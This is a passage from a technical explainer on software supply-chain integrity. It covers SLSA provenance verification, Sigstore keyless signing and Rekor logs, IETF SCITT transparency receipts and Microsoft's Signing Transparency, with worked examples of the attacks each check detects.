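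The builder ID stands for everything a verifier has to trust for the record to be true, including the platform's hardware and staff. A platform that offers more than one degree of security must use a different ID for each. GitHub Actions, for instance, can run a build on GitHub's machines or on the customer's, and a verifier may trust only GitHub's.

### How a verifier checks provenance

The verifier determines the SLSA level, since no field in the provenance records it. It uses a list, prepared in advance, of the platforms it recognises, the keys or identities that sign for them, and the highest level it trusts each one to reach. If the verifier doubts a platform's claim to level 3, it can list that platform at level 2.

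With this list, the verifier does the following:

1. Check the signature on the envelope against the recognised keys or identities.
2. Check that the digest in the subject matches the artifact.
3. Check that the predicate type is SLSA provenance.
4. Look up the signer and builder ID together in the list to find the level. An unknown pair gets level 1 at most.
5. Compare the builder, source repository, build type and external parameters with the values expected for this package, and reject any external parameter it doesn't recognise.
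6. Optionally, check the dependencies in the same way.

A verifier that stops after the fourth step can accept a malicious release. Suppose an attacker steals the password that `parser` uses to upload releases. The attacker copies the repository to `mallory/parser`, adds malicious code, builds it on GitHub's machines and uploads the result. The signature is genuine, the digest matches and the platform is one the verifier trusts at level 3. Only the fifth step exposes the attack, because the provenance lists `mallory/parser` as the source repository and the verifier expects `acme/parser`.

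The same step catches an attacker who uses the right repository but runs `debug.yml` instead of `release.yml`, or sets a compiler option that changes what the program does. It won't catch someone who can add malicious code to the official release branch, because all the values will be as expected. SLSA's procedure assumes that the attacker can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository. The Source track covers attacks on the repository.

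In the Go programming language, a package's name is the address of its repository, so the name supplies the main expected value. Elsewhere, the producer may declare the expected values, but an attacker who can edit the declaration can make a malicious repository the expected one. SLSA suggests requiring two people to approve such edits.

Another option is to accept a package's first release and compare each later one with it. PyPI, the main Python registry, now does something close to this. According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), PyPI shows a warning if the repository or workflow behind a release has changed since an earlier version, or if a project has stopped providing attestations. These are only warnings, because a project may have a good reason for the change, such as a new name. The comparison can't detect a package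 that was malicious from its first release.

A registry can run the checks when it receives a package, which protects all its users. If someone later broke into the registry and swapped the file, these checks would not detect it, so SLSA also describes checks by the user's installer. Outside monitors can check packages too, but they help only if someone acts on what they find.

### Verification summary attestations

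All this is a lot to ask of someone who just wants to install a program. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, has signed its container images for years. The signature shows that an image went through the project's official release process, but not how it was built. In practice, few users check the provenance. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) points out that to do so, they need to know who builds each image, which identity signs for it, and which platform and repository to expect.

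A verification summary attestation (VSA) lets one party do the checking for others. That party, such as a registry, checks the provenance against a policy and signs the result. The user then checks only the summary. For `parser`, the main part of its predicate might read:

```
"verifier": { "id": "<the registry's checking service>" },
"resourceUri": "<where to download parser-2.1.tar.gz>",
"policy": { "uri": "<the registry's policy>" },
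"dependencyLevels": { "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_1": 8, "SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3": 5 },
"verifiedLevels": ["SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3"],
"verificationResult": "PASSED"
```

The user checks the signature, the artifact's digest and the predicate type, and checks that the signer is allowed to sign for the named verifier. The result must be `PASSED`, and the level must be high enough. The user must also compare `resourceUri` with the package they asked for. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the download could replace `parser` with a malicious package that has its own valid summary.

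VSAs also let a company publish a summary and keep the provenance private if it doesn't want to reveal its suppliers, or that a release fixes a flaw that is not yet public. But users then have to trust the verifier, and an attacker who takes it over can sign a `PASSED` result for anything.

The Source track relies heavily on these summaries. SLSA sets no common format for source provenance because source control systems work so differently, but each system must issue a summary for every revision at level 1 or above. The specification is inconsistent about level 4, since its list of permitted values for source summaries stops at level 3, while its general definition of a VSA includes Source level 4.

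### What SLSA leaves out

SLSA lists three main areas outside its scope. It does not assess whether developers write secure code. It does not protect users from a producer who intends to harm them. A package's level also does not cover the packages it depends on, so a program at Build level 3 may include a library at level 0 that contains a backdoor.

A program's SLSA level deliberately excludes its dependencies. If a program could reach a level only after all its dependencies had, work would have to start at the far end of the supply chain, with the compilers used to build other compilers, and every other project would have to wait. Independent levels let each project improve on its own. Users can check each dependency separately, or read a VSA's count of dependencies at each level. In the summary for `parser`, 5 dependencies reached Build level 3 and 8 reached only level 1. If a summary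 omits the field for these counts, the verifier is making no claim about dependencies.

SLSA also does not currently address the loss of code or records. A producer may delete the source code after a build, and a registry may stop serving a package or its provenance. SLSA does not address flaws in source control software either.

### The draft tracks

Two more tracks are still drafts. The Build Environment track addresses the Build track's reliance on a trusted platform, and the Dependency track covers dependencies, which the Build track leaves out. SLSA's *Current activities* warns that the Build Environment track's requirements may change significantly, and invites comments on a formal proposal for the Dependency track.

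SLSA's *Build Environment track* would let outsiders check the machine that runs a build. Platforms usually start each build from an image, a stored template of the operating system and tools. At level 1, the platform checks signed provenance for this image, which exposes tampering with the image on its way to the platform. At level 2, the host computes digests of the main components as the environment starts, and the platform compares them with signed reference values. This can reveal changes an attacker made to the environment through the build platform. Level 3 adds hardware attestation, in which a physical chip provides evidence about the host as well, to guard against an attacker inside the cloud provider's software. Malicious software already in the approved image could get around all three levels, and an attacker with physical access to the hardware remains a risk.

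The Dependency track concerns organisations that use other people's packages. Most open-source projects don't publish provenance, so these organisations can't check it for every dependency. The track would instead have each organisation record how a package came in. At level 1 the record identifies the package by name, version and digest. At level 2 every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, comes through one controlled system, which checks its integrity and signs the record. At level 3 the network blocks every other route, and code from a package cannot reach the signing key. SLSA added this last requirement in response to Shai-Hulud, a series of worms that spread through npm packages and stole credentials when developers installed the packages.

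The levels grade the record rather than the package. Level 3 is called "Screened", but under the detailed requirements an organisation could reach it without scanning for malware, as long as the record shows which checks the organisation ran. The draft's summary table contradicts this by still listing malware screening as a requirement for level 3.

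## How does Sigstore sign without long-lived keys?

in-toto and SLSA both leave it to the verifier to know whose signatures to trust. Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias (2022), in *Sigstore*, observed that few projects signed their software at all, and proposed a system that asks much less of developers. The signer logs in with an account they already have, receives a certificate that lasts ten minutes, signs, and throws the private key away. People often call this "keyless" signing, although it does use a key for a moment.

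Sigstore runs a free public service whose main parts are Fulcio, a certificate authority, and Rekor, the log of signatures. Cosign, first written for container images, is its best-known client program. In the nine months between the paper's draft and its publication, Rekor grew from 2 million to 6 million entries, according to Sigstore. The software registries Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central have since adopted in-toto attestations signed with Sigstore.

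### Signing a release

Suppose the release workflow of `parser`, the invented package from the SLSA example, signs its finished file. It needs one command:

```
cosign sign-blob --bundle parser-2.1.tar.gz.sigstore.json parser-2.1.tar.gz
```

Under Sigstore's *Spec* for client programs, Cosign then goes through these steps:

1. It obtains an OIDC token. GitHub issues one that identifies the workflow `release.yml` in `acme/parser`. A person would instead log in through a browser, and the token would usually contain their email address.
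2. It creates a key pair in memory. The private key never reaches the disk or Sigstore's servers.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity, valid from 09:16:42 to 09:26:42. The certificate also names the issuer, the identity provider that vouched for the workflow.
4. It computes the file's digest and signs it with the private key.
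5. It sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, a service that returns the hash with the current time, 09:16:44, and signs both.
6. It sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor. Rekor checks the signature, adds an entry to the log and returns evidence of the entry.
7. It discards the private key and saves everything else in a file called a bundle.

The timestamp covers the signature and not just the file, because a timestamp on the file alone would show only that the file existed at 09:16:44. Someone could have signed it much later.

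Fulcio records the certificates it issues in its own log, separate from Rekor. Each certificate must contain the log's signed promise to include it, so Fulcio needs the promise before it can finish the certificate. It first submits a precertificate, which contains a marker that makes it unusable. The log returns the promise, and Fulcio adds it to the final certificate, as Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains.

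The bundle for `parser` looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "verificationMaterial": {
    "certificate": { "rawBytes": "<Fulcio's certificate>" },
    "tlogEntries": [ "<Rekor's entry and evidence of inclusion>" ],
    "timestampVerificationData": "<the signed time>"
  },
  "messageSignature": {
    "messageDigest": { "algorithm": "SHA2_256", "digest": "<file's digest>" },
    "signature": "<signature>"
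  }
}
```

If the workflow signs an in-toto attestation, the bundle contains a DSSE envelope in place of the last part.

### Verifying it after the certificate has expired

A user who installs `parser` a year later has the file, the bundle and Sigstore's own public keys. By then the certificate is long out of date. A web browser would reject an expired certificate, but a Sigstore client asks only whether the certificate was valid when the workflow signed. It has to establish that time first:

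1. Check the timestamp authority's signature and read the time, 09:16:44.
2. Check that the certificate leads back to Fulcio's root certificate, as if the current time were 09:16:44. Check the certificate log's promise too.
3. Compare the identity and issuer in the certificate with the ones the user expects.
4. Check that the Rekor entry is genuine and contains the same signature, certificate and file digest.
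5. Check the signature on the file with the public key in the certificate.

If any step fails, the client rejects the file. None of the steps requires a connection to Sigstore, because the bundle already contains the evidence. A stricter client may still request fresh proofs from the logs.

Suppose a thief copied the private key before Cosign discarded it, and uses it at 10:00 to sign malware. An honest timestamp authority will record 10:00, more than half an hour after the certificate expired, so the second step fails. With a conventional certificate valid for two years, the thief could keep signing until somebody noticed and revoked the certificate.

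If an attacker hijacks the `acme/parser` workflow and signs malware within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, that signature keeps passing all five checks even after the certificate expires. Sigstore leaves the withdrawal of bad signatures to each verifier's policy, which could, for example, include a list of blocked files.

The scheme depends on a trustworthy clock. Sigstore clients at first took the time from Rekor, and may still do so with version 1 of the log. But according to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, this time comes from Rekor's internal clock and is not part of the log's Merkle tree, so Rekor's operator could change it and every inclusion proof would still pass. Sigstore's *Security model*, last updated in 2022, wrongly states that nobody can tamper with these times later. Using a separate timestamp authority removes this dependence on Rekor's clock. Anyone can run one, so a registry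 that uses Sigstore's public service can still control the clock.

### Naming the expected signer

The third step, comparing identities, ties the file to `acme`. Anyone with a Google account can get a Fulcio certificate and sign anything. If an attacker signs a malicious `parser-2.1.tar.gz` as `mallory@example.com`, the Fulcio certificate is genuine, the entry is in Rekor and the signature matches the file. A verifier who checks everything except the identity learns only that somebody signed the file, and would accept the malicious version.

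Cosign therefore refuses to verify a keyless signature unless the user supplies both an identity and an issuer:

```
cosign verify-blob parser-2.1.tar.gz \
  --bundle parser-2.1.tar.gz.sigstore.json \
  --certificate-identity "<acme/parser, release.yml, tag v2.1>" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "<GitHub Actions>"
```

The issuer matters because two identity providers may both vouch for the same email address. Suppose `alice@example.com` signs through Google, and another provider that Fulcio accepts is careless about checking who owns an address. An attacker could use that provider to get a certificate with Alice's correct email but the wrong issuer. In a 2022 GitHub issue, *What does the email in a Fulcio certificate mean?*, Newman reported several cases where people recommended checking the email without the issuer.

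Cosign also accepts patterns, which are convenient because a workflow's identity changes with every tag, but it is easy to write one that matches too much. An example from Sigstore accepts any identity that begins with the address of one repository, so it would accept a signature from `debug.yml` as well as one from `release.yml`. A pattern that stopped after `acme`, without the slash after it, would also match an attacker's account called `acme-evil`.

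Users have to learn the right identity from somewhere. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises projects to publish it where only trusted people can edit it, and gives the example of the Python Software Foundation, whose website has a table of the release manager's email address and issuer for each signed Python release. This is less work than distributing keys, because an email address stays the same from one signature to the next, but users still have to find the table and trust it.

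According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a signature with the right identity guarantees only that someone logged in to Sigstore as that identity at the time of signing. The account may have been stolen, and, as with any signature, the file may be unsafe.

### How clients learn Sigstore's own keys

Every check above relies on Fulcio's root certificate and the public keys of Sigstore's logs and timestamp authority. An attacker who could replace these on the user's machine could forge everything else. Sigstore distributes them through The Update Framework (TUF), which Datadog also uses for its in-toto layouts.

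Five root keys are at the top, kept offline by holders from different companies and universities. Sigstore set up the first keys in a public ceremony. Torres-Arias was one of the five holders in 2021, according to *Signing is for the bad days* (2026). Changing the top-level keys requires signatures from three of the five holders, so one thief or one dishonest holder can't do it alone.

A client comes with an earlier root file, which lists the root keys. To update, it downloads the newer versions in order and accepts each one only if it is signed with enough of the keys the client already trusts. Starting from the latest root file, the client checks further signed files to verify two files that it uses directly. The trusted root contains the public keys for verifying signatures and the period in which each key is valid. The signing config contains the addresses of the services that a signer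 should use.

TUF also lets Sigstore recover from a break-in. If someone steals Fulcio's key, the root holders can mark it as compromised from a certain date, and signatures made before then remain valid. TUF's files expire, so an attacker who blocks updates to keep a victim trusting the stolen key will eventually cause an error.

### What an attacker gains from each part

The 2022 paper includes a formal model of attacks on Sigstore. The *Threat Model* page presents a similar analysis of what an attacker could do with each component.

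| What the attacker controls | What they can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The signer's account | Sign anything that verifiers trust this account to sign | Two-factor login; the signatures appear in the logs; recovery is up to the identity provider |
| The identity provider | Sign as any of the provider's users | The certificates and signatures appear in the logs |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates for any identity from any provider | The certificates appear in Fulcio's log; the TUF root holders can revoke Fulcio's key |
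| Fulcio's certificate log | Hide certificates, show different users different logs, or block new certificates | Monitors may notice; the attacker still cannot sign as anyone |
| Rekor | Deny that valid signatures exist, or change times so that a late signature looks valid | Monitors may notice deletions; the TUF root holders can replace the log's key |
| The TUF root | Impersonate every Sigstore service | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore's administrators cannot recover |

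An attacker who takes over Rekor gains little from that alone. They can change times to make an expired certificate look valid, but they can't use the certificate unless its private key has leaked, and the client should have destroyed that key. If the verifier also requires a time from a separate authority, the attacker would have to break into that authority too.

Fulcio is a much more valuable target. An attacker with its signing key can create a new key pair and a certificate in anyone's name, and the verifier in the `parser` example would accept the certificate. The certificate needs the certificate log's promise to include it, so the real `acme` could find it in the log. An attacker who also controls the log could sign that promise without ever adding the certificate. A verifier that checks only the promise would not detect this, though a Rekor entry would still expose the false signature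 to anyone looking for it.

Most of the limits in the table work only after the attack, and only if someone watches the logs.

The identity provider is the weak point that Sigstore can do least about. Sigstore recommends two-factor login for every account that signs, but Fulcio cannot check through OIDC whether an account uses it. In *DiVerify*, Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024) argue that such signing schemes give verifiers no checkable information about the circumstances of signing. If malware obtains a token on a developer's laptop, Fulcio issues the same certificate as it would after an ordinary login.

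Signers also have few identity providers to choose from. The Fulcio service accepts chiefly Google, Microsoft and GitHub for people, along with certain platforms that run automated workflows. Since 2024, Sigstore's maintainers have been able to add a build platform by editing a configuration file instead of writing new code. Each addition gives workflows more choice, but it also adds an organisation whose security failure would let an attacker sign as its users. A developer who loses access to an account can no longer sign under that identity and has to persuade users to accept a new one.

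### Rekor v2

Adopters interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) valued the public log, but six of them also named its constraints as a weakness. Sigstore has since rebuilt it. Version 2 became generally available on 10 October 2025, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes what changed:

| | Rekor v1 | Rekor v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A live database that answers a query for each entry | Static files called tiles |
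| Address | One permanent address | A new address for each new log, such as `log2025-1` |
| Time | Rekor signs the time itself | A separate timestamp authority |
| Search | An index, kept on a best-effort basis | None |
| Attestations | Stored in some cases, though Sigstore already discouraged it | Not stored |
| Entry types | Eleven | Two: `hashedrekord` for files and `dsse` for attestations |

A tile holds a fixed block of the log and never changes once it is full, so ordinary web caches can serve copies of it. This makes the log cheaper to run and much faster to read in bulk, but signers wait a few seconds while Rekor adds entries in batches. The design also allows for witnesses, outside parties that confirm existing entries have not been changed or removed.

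Sigstore starts new logs at new addresses to keep each log to a manageable size. The addresses include the year, but they are expected to change about every six months, according to Sigstore's *rekor tiles* code repository. A workflow with a fixed address will stop working when Sigstore freezes that log, so clients should take the address from the signing config that TUF delivers. Anyone who relied on Rekor to keep their attestations now has to store them with the artifact.

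The `dsse` entry type is already being phased out. A client used to send Rekor the whole DSSE envelope, which could be large. Newer clients send only a digest and signature, and log attestations as `hashedrekord` entries too. The change has caused some trouble for early adopters. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the documentation for the AICR command-line tool, requires at least version 3.1.0 of Cosign, because older versions write `dsse` entries to the new log, and no released version of Sigstore's Go library could verify those entries.

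NVIDIA moved to v2 of the log early because it wanted to search for misuse of its release identity, and a scan of v1 ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. NVIDIA's tool requires a timestamp authority when signing to v2, because nobody could verify the signature without one.

Most signers still use Rekor v1. In October 2025 Sigstore planned to make v2 the default within months, and it still expected to in spring 2026, but it later dropped the plan. According to Sigstore's *Rekor evolution*, the public service will keep v1 as its default "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 runs in production, and Cosign and the Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust clients support it, but signers have to choose it.

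The reason is that Sigstore also has to switch to post-quantum algorithms, which will break older clients too, and the project would rather disrupt its users once than twice. The switch is needed because a large quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that Sigstore uses. The new signatures are also far larger. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) gives a signature size of 70 to 72 bytes for the current default and 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA-65, one of the replacements. A bundle contains several signatures, from Fulcio, the logs and the signer, and each would grow.

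Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a design that would change verification and log entries as well as the algorithms. The verifier would need little besides a checkpoint (the log's signed root), and log entries in the new format would reveal less about the signer.

Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how Sigstore replaced the single combination of algorithms written into most of its code with a list of approved combinations. Operators of Fulcio and Rekor servers can restrict this list further. The choice of algorithms comes from configuration, never from the signed data. Some older token formats let the data specify its own algorithm, and attackers exploited this by specifying "none", which certain programs accepted as a valid signature.

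### Privacy and private deployments

Sigstore's public logs can expose signers' personal information as well as help expose attackers. When a person signs, their email address goes into a certificate, which is recorded in public logs that nobody can edit. Sigstore warned in 2022 that this happens even if GitHub hides the address on the person's profile. Cosign warns users that they can't remove the information later and asks them to confirm. Automated workflows avoid much of the problem because their certificates name a repository instead of a person, but a company may not want to publish the names of its private repositories.

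Rekor's file entries contain a digest and not the file, but an outsider who can guess which file someone signed can still compute its digest and look for a match.

*Speranza* (Merrill, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports that proposals to add Sigstore to RubyGems and Crates.io, the registries for Ruby and Rust, stalled partly over privacy. It presents an alternative in which the registry publishes a commitment for each authorised maintainer, a value that hides the maintainer's identity but is bound to it. The certificate contains a second commitment to the same identity, which looks unrelated to the first. The maintainer attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that both commitments hide the same identity without learning what it is.

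In the prototype, signing and verifying each took less than a millisecond. The registry and the certificate authority would still be able to identify the signer. More seriously, maintainers could no longer search the log for misuse of their own names, which is the main protection against fraudulent certificates from Fulcio.

Signers who want privacy today have simpler choices. They can use a pseudonymous account, if the provider allows it, or sign with a conventional key and record the signature in Rekor without an email address. With the second option, they must again protect a key and tell users about it.

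Organisations more often run their own copies of Fulcio and Rekor and restrict who can read them. A private deployment can use the company's own login system as its identity provider, which removes the dependence on Google or GitHub. It can also accept only particular algorithms. Trail of Bits demonstrated a private Rekor that rejected a signature made with Sigstore's usual algorithm.

The company then has to run and protect these services and distribute its own root keys to every verifier. It also loses the outsiders who monitor the public logs. If an administrator alters a log that only the company can read, only the company can detect the change, so it has to set up its own monitoring. Red Hat sells a packaged version of Sigstore for private use, with the log monitor off by default.

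## What does SCITT standardise, and how does it differ from Sigstore's log?

Rekor, Sigstore's log, is one program with one main public service, designed around Sigstore's own way of signing. SCITT is a set of standards for logs of signed statements, and each log's operator decides which signers to accept. The IETF published the two core documents in 2026 as RFCs, the numbered documents in which it publishes its standards. Birkholz and colleagues describe the architecture in RFC 9943. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942; Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format of a receipt.

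In SCITT, a transparency service operates a log, and an issuer signs each statement. A statement can be any data about an artifact, such as an SBOM, SLSA provenance or an end-of-life notice for a product. The service does not need to interpret the statement, and the issuer may encrypt it.

### From statement to receipt

Suppose a software vendor wants to register the SBOM of a new release.

1. The vendor puts the SBOM into a COSE envelope and signs it. COSE is a signing format for CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON. The envelope has a protected header, which the signature covers, an unprotected header, which it doesn't, a payload (the SBOM) and the signature.
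2. The vendor, or a client acting for it, sends this signed statement to a transparency service.
3. The service checks the signature and the required header fields. It also checks the issuer's identity against its trust anchors, the authorities it has decided to rely on.
4. It applies its registration policy, which may add further conditions.
5. It empties the unprotected header and appends the statement to its log.
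6. It returns a receipt, which the client places in the unprotected header.

A statement with its receipt attached is called a transparent statement. The receipt goes in the statement's unprotected header. Adding it there does not invalidate the vendor's signature, which does not cover that header, or the receipt, because the log's copy of the statement has that header empty. The vendor can also register the same statement with several services and attach all their receipts.

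A user who already has the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service. RFC 9943 allows the user to check one receipt without checking the vendor's signature. This saves work, but a dishonest service could then attribute a statement to a vendor that never signed it.

### Reading the header and the receipt

RFC 9943 includes a worked example. This is its protected header, with notes on the right:

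```
{
  1:  -7,                            signature algorithm (ES256)
  3:  "application/example+json",    type of payload
  4:  h'50685f55...',                key identifier
  15: {
    1: "software.vendor.example",    issuer
    2: "vendor.product.example"      subject
  }
}
```

COSE uses numbers as field names to save space. (The RFC omits the quotation marks, so anyone who copies its examples into a parser gets an error. Slides from the working group's July meeting, published by IETF (2026), propose a correction.)

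Every statement must name an issuer and a subject. The issuer chooses the subject, which groups statements about the same thing. A researcher might report a weakness in a product, the vendor might confirm it and suggest a workaround, and a later statement might announce a patched version. If these statements all use the same subject, a user can collect the whole history. But the subject may be only a name, so to tie a statement to an artifact's exact bytes, the issuer has to include a digest, as an in-toto Statement does.

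The receipt is also a COSE message, and the service signs it:

```
protected header
  1:    -7                                 signature algorithm (ES256)
  4:    h'50685f55...'                     key identifier
  395:  1                                  type of log
  15:   { 1: "transparency.vendor.example",
          2: "vendor.product.example" }    service and subject
unprotected header
  396:  tree size 8, leaf index 7, and three digests
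payload
  nil
signature
  h'10f6b12a...'
```

Log type 1 is the SHA-256 Merkle tree that web certificate logs use. Counting starts at 0, so leaf 7 of 8 is d7 in the tree shown in the first section, and the three digests are h6, h45 and h0123. The user calculates:

```
h7    = H(0x00 || d7)
h67   = H(0x01 || h6    || h7)
h4567 = H(0x01 || h45   || h67)
root  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

Here d7 is the signed statement with its unprotected header empty. The user puts the root into the receipt's empty payload and checks the service's signature. If the statement, the proof or the signature is wrong, the check fails. The receipt omits the root so that every program has to compute it. If the root were included, a program could check the signature on it without ever comparing it with the proof.

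A receipt can carry a consistency proof instead of an inclusion proof. RFC 9942 defines both proofs only for log type 1, but later standards can add other log types.

The tree size in a receipt can reveal more than the operator intends. Steele and colleagues describe a log that contains only notices of security breaches, where each receipt would reveal how many breaches came before.

### Why the policy itself goes into the log

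A SCITT service can restrict which statements it registers. For example, a car maker might run one that accepts SBOMs only from its approved suppliers. A service authenticates issuers using trust anchors, which might include a certificate authority's root certificate or a pointer to an OIDC identity provider. It may also accept every statement from an issuer it can authenticate, as long as its policy states this.

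A receipt therefore means only that the statement met the policy in force at the time. Suppose an employee of the car maker wants to register an SBOM from supplier C, which the company has not approved. The employee could loosen the policy, register the SBOM and restore the policy a minute later, and the receipt would look like any other.

RFC 9943 guards against this by requiring the service to register its policy and trust anchors as signed statements in the same log, and to apply the most recent policy there. The log would then look like this:

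```
0  policy: accept suppliers A and B
1  SBOM from A
2  SBOM from B
3  policy: accept suppliers A, B and C
4  SBOM from C
5  policy: accept suppliers A and B
```

The employee can still make the change, but entries 3 and 5 record it permanently. Without entry 3, an auditor who replays the log would find that entry 4 broke the policy. The service must give auditors enough information to repeat every check, including any certificates it relied on.

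The first policy needs special treatment because no earlier policy exists to approve it. A service may start with a built-in policy, accept the first statement it receives as its policy without checking it, or let an administrator set one through a separate authenticated interface. Birkholz and colleagues prefer methods that use only logged statements, since outsiders can audit them without knowing how the service works. They consider a built-in policy unsuitable for a long-lived service if nobody can update it, because the service may need to correct a mistake.

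### Large and secret payloads

Some payloads are too large to send to a service, and others are confidential. The issuer can instead sign a statement whose payload is a digest of the real file. Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), in *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, give an example for an SBOM. The protected header has three extra fields:

```
258: -16                        hash algorithm (SHA-256)
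259: "application/spdx+json"    type of the original file
260: "<address of the file>"    where to find it
```

COSE also allows a "detached" payload, which is sent separately from the envelope. The service still needs the full file to check the signature, because the signature covers all of it. If the payload is a digest of the file instead, the service can check the signature without access to the file.

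The service then can't apply any rule about the file's contents. If the file later disappears from its address, the log still proves that the issuer signed a certain digest, but nobody can recover the file from that digest. The issuer or someone else has to keep a copy of the file.

### SCITT compared with Rekor

*Rekor* describes Sigstore's log as a record of signed metadata from a software project's supply chain, which others can query when deciding what to trust. SCITT has much the same purpose but standardises less of the surrounding system.

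| | Rekor | SCITT |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A program and a public service | Standards that any program can implement |
| Content | Signatures on files and attestations | Signed statements of any kind |
| Who can register | Anyone with a valid signature | Issuers that meet the service's policy |
| Identity | Usually a certificate from Fulcio | Whatever trust anchors the service chooses |
| Number of logs | One main public service, plus private copies | Many independent services, each with its own policy |
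| Client software | Cosign and others | None specified |

SCITT suits groups of organisations that already have their own certificates and rules. For example, a car maker and its suppliers would not need to sign through GitHub or Google, or publish their statements publicly. Competing organisations can also run separate services, and each user decides which ones to trust.

This flexibility leaves more work for adopters. A developer who installs Cosign gets a certificate authority, a log and a way to get the keys for both. An organisation that adopts SCITT has to choose how issuers prove their identity, write a policy and tell users which services to trust. Two receipts in the same format may come from services with different policies, so a user needs to know the service's policy as well as its key.

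### What the threat model leaves open

RFC 9943 assumes that both issuers and transparency services can be dishonest or compromised. Its strongest guarantee is that nobody can frame an issuer for a statement it did not sign, or a service for one it did not register, as long as their keys stay secure.

An issuer can register a false statement, by mistake or on purpose. The receipt proves who made the claim, and the issuer can't later deny it. Another issuer can register a contradictory statement, but registration does not establish which one is true.

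An issuer can also withhold statements. For example, a vendor could register ten clean vulnerability scans and leave out one that found problems. Birkholz and colleagues advise users to reject statements without a receipt from a service they trust. This stops a vendor from showing one customer an unregistered statement, but users still can't learn from a log about a scan the vendor never registered.

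A user who only checks receipts offline can miss newer statements. An issuer that learns of a problem should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject, but the old statement's receipt remains valid. The user has to consult the log to find the new statement.

The largest gap is in handling stolen keys. RFC 9943 tells issuers and services to announce a theft clearly, but leaves revocation methods out of scope. RFC 9942 acknowledges that a service may need to revoke or suspend a receipt, but doesn't define how. If a service's signing key is stolen, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key, but any honest statements registered after that point would need to be registered again.

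Entries appear in the order in which the service registered them, which may differ from the order in which issuers signed them. If the time of a claim matters, the issuer must put a timestamp in the protected header. Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud give the example of the statement "it is raining", which someone could register again on a dry day.

### The API and the CCF profile

RFC 9943 doesn't specify how a client program communicates with a service. The Reference APIs document does this with a few web requests:

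| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| `GET /.well-known/scitt-keys` | The service's public keys for checking receipts |
| `POST /entries` | Registers a signed statement |
| `GET /entries/{id}` | Returns the receipt for an entry, or a fresh one |

Registration may take a while, so the service can reply with an address where the client will later find the receipt. The client needs to collect it, since a failed registration could otherwise go unnoticed. Services should keep their old public keys available for as long as anyone may need them to check receipts.

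The API has no request for listing the log or searching it by subject. RFC 9943 leaves each service to define how auditors read its statements, so a program written to the standard API can register a statement with any service but can't monitor them all the same way.

In August 2026 the API specification had passed its reviews and was waiting for an editor at the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication.

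A second draft, *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), was further behind. According to IETF's *Review request* (2026), the working group had requested its publication, but the IETF's steering group had not yet approved it. The draft defines receipts for logs that use the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), Microsoft's open-source software for shared ledgers. CCF runs a ledger on several machines inside hardware enclaves, protected areas that isolate a program from the machine's operator.

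CCF needs its own profile because its log entries contain more than the signed statement. It computes the digest of each entry as follows:

```
leaf = H(transaction digest || H(evidence) || statement digest)
```

The transaction digest covers the ledger's complete internal record of the entry, for auditors who want to examine it. The evidence lets a machine save an entry to disk before the other machines have agreed to it, but CCF releases a receipt only after they agree. An ordinary user needs the digest and the evidence to compute the root but can otherwise ignore them.

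CCF also omits the prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 that certificate logs use to tell entries from pairs of digests. The hash input is always 96 bytes for an entry and 64 for a pair, so a verifier can't confuse the two.

### Microsoft's Signing Transparency

The main SCITT deployment is Microsoft's Signing Transparency, which runs on CCF. Microsoft (2025) announced a preview on 3 November 2025 as a way to expose the misuse of stolen signing keys. A thief can still make a valid signature, but must either register it where others can see it or leave it without a receipt. Microsoft now describes the service as generally available, although it covers only four of the company's own cloud services:

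- Azure Attestation, which checks evidence from secure hardware
- Azure Key Vault Managed HSM, which stores customers' cryptographic keys
- Azure confidential ledger, a tamper-evident database
- Signing Transparency itself

For each release, the responsible team registers a statement about the build. Microsoft gives a sample payload for a service that runs in an Intel enclave, shortened here:

```
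{
  "source": { "commit": "...", "branch": "refs/heads/main" },
  "build": { "id": "...", "number": "..." },
  "sgx-enclave": { "mrenclave": "...", ... }
}
```

The `mrenclave` value is a digest of the code and data that the processor loads into the enclave. A customer can obtain this value from the running service through hardware attestation. If it matches the registered value, the customer knows that the service is running a build Microsoft registered, and which commit Microsoft says it came from. Ordinary provenance describes how someone built a file, but does not show whether a remote server is running it. The customer still has to trust Microsoft's build record or try to reproduce the build, and somebody has to read the source code to judge whether it is safe.

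Microsoft both issues these statements and operates the log, and the enclaves are meant to make up for the lack of an independent operator. According to Microsoft, the log's signing key never leaves its AMD enclaves, where the registration policy also runs. An administrator therefore can't skip the policy for one statement without breaking the hardware's protection.

An attacker who defeats the enclaves could still sign different versions of the log for different users. A malicious operator could also abuse crash recovery, in which a new group of machines takes over the old ledger, by starting from an earlier copy that lacks the latest entries. Users can detect this only if they have kept their receipts and check them against the new ledger.

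Microsoft also says its receipts include "freshness proofs" that prevent an attacker from substituting an older, vulnerable release, but the draft CCF profile contains no such proof. Its receipts show that an entry is in the log, and an old release's receipt remains valid after a new release appears. The security version number that Microsoft requires in each statement gives better protection. This number rises over time, so a verifier can reject statements whose number is below a chosen minimum.

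### The IOActive assessment

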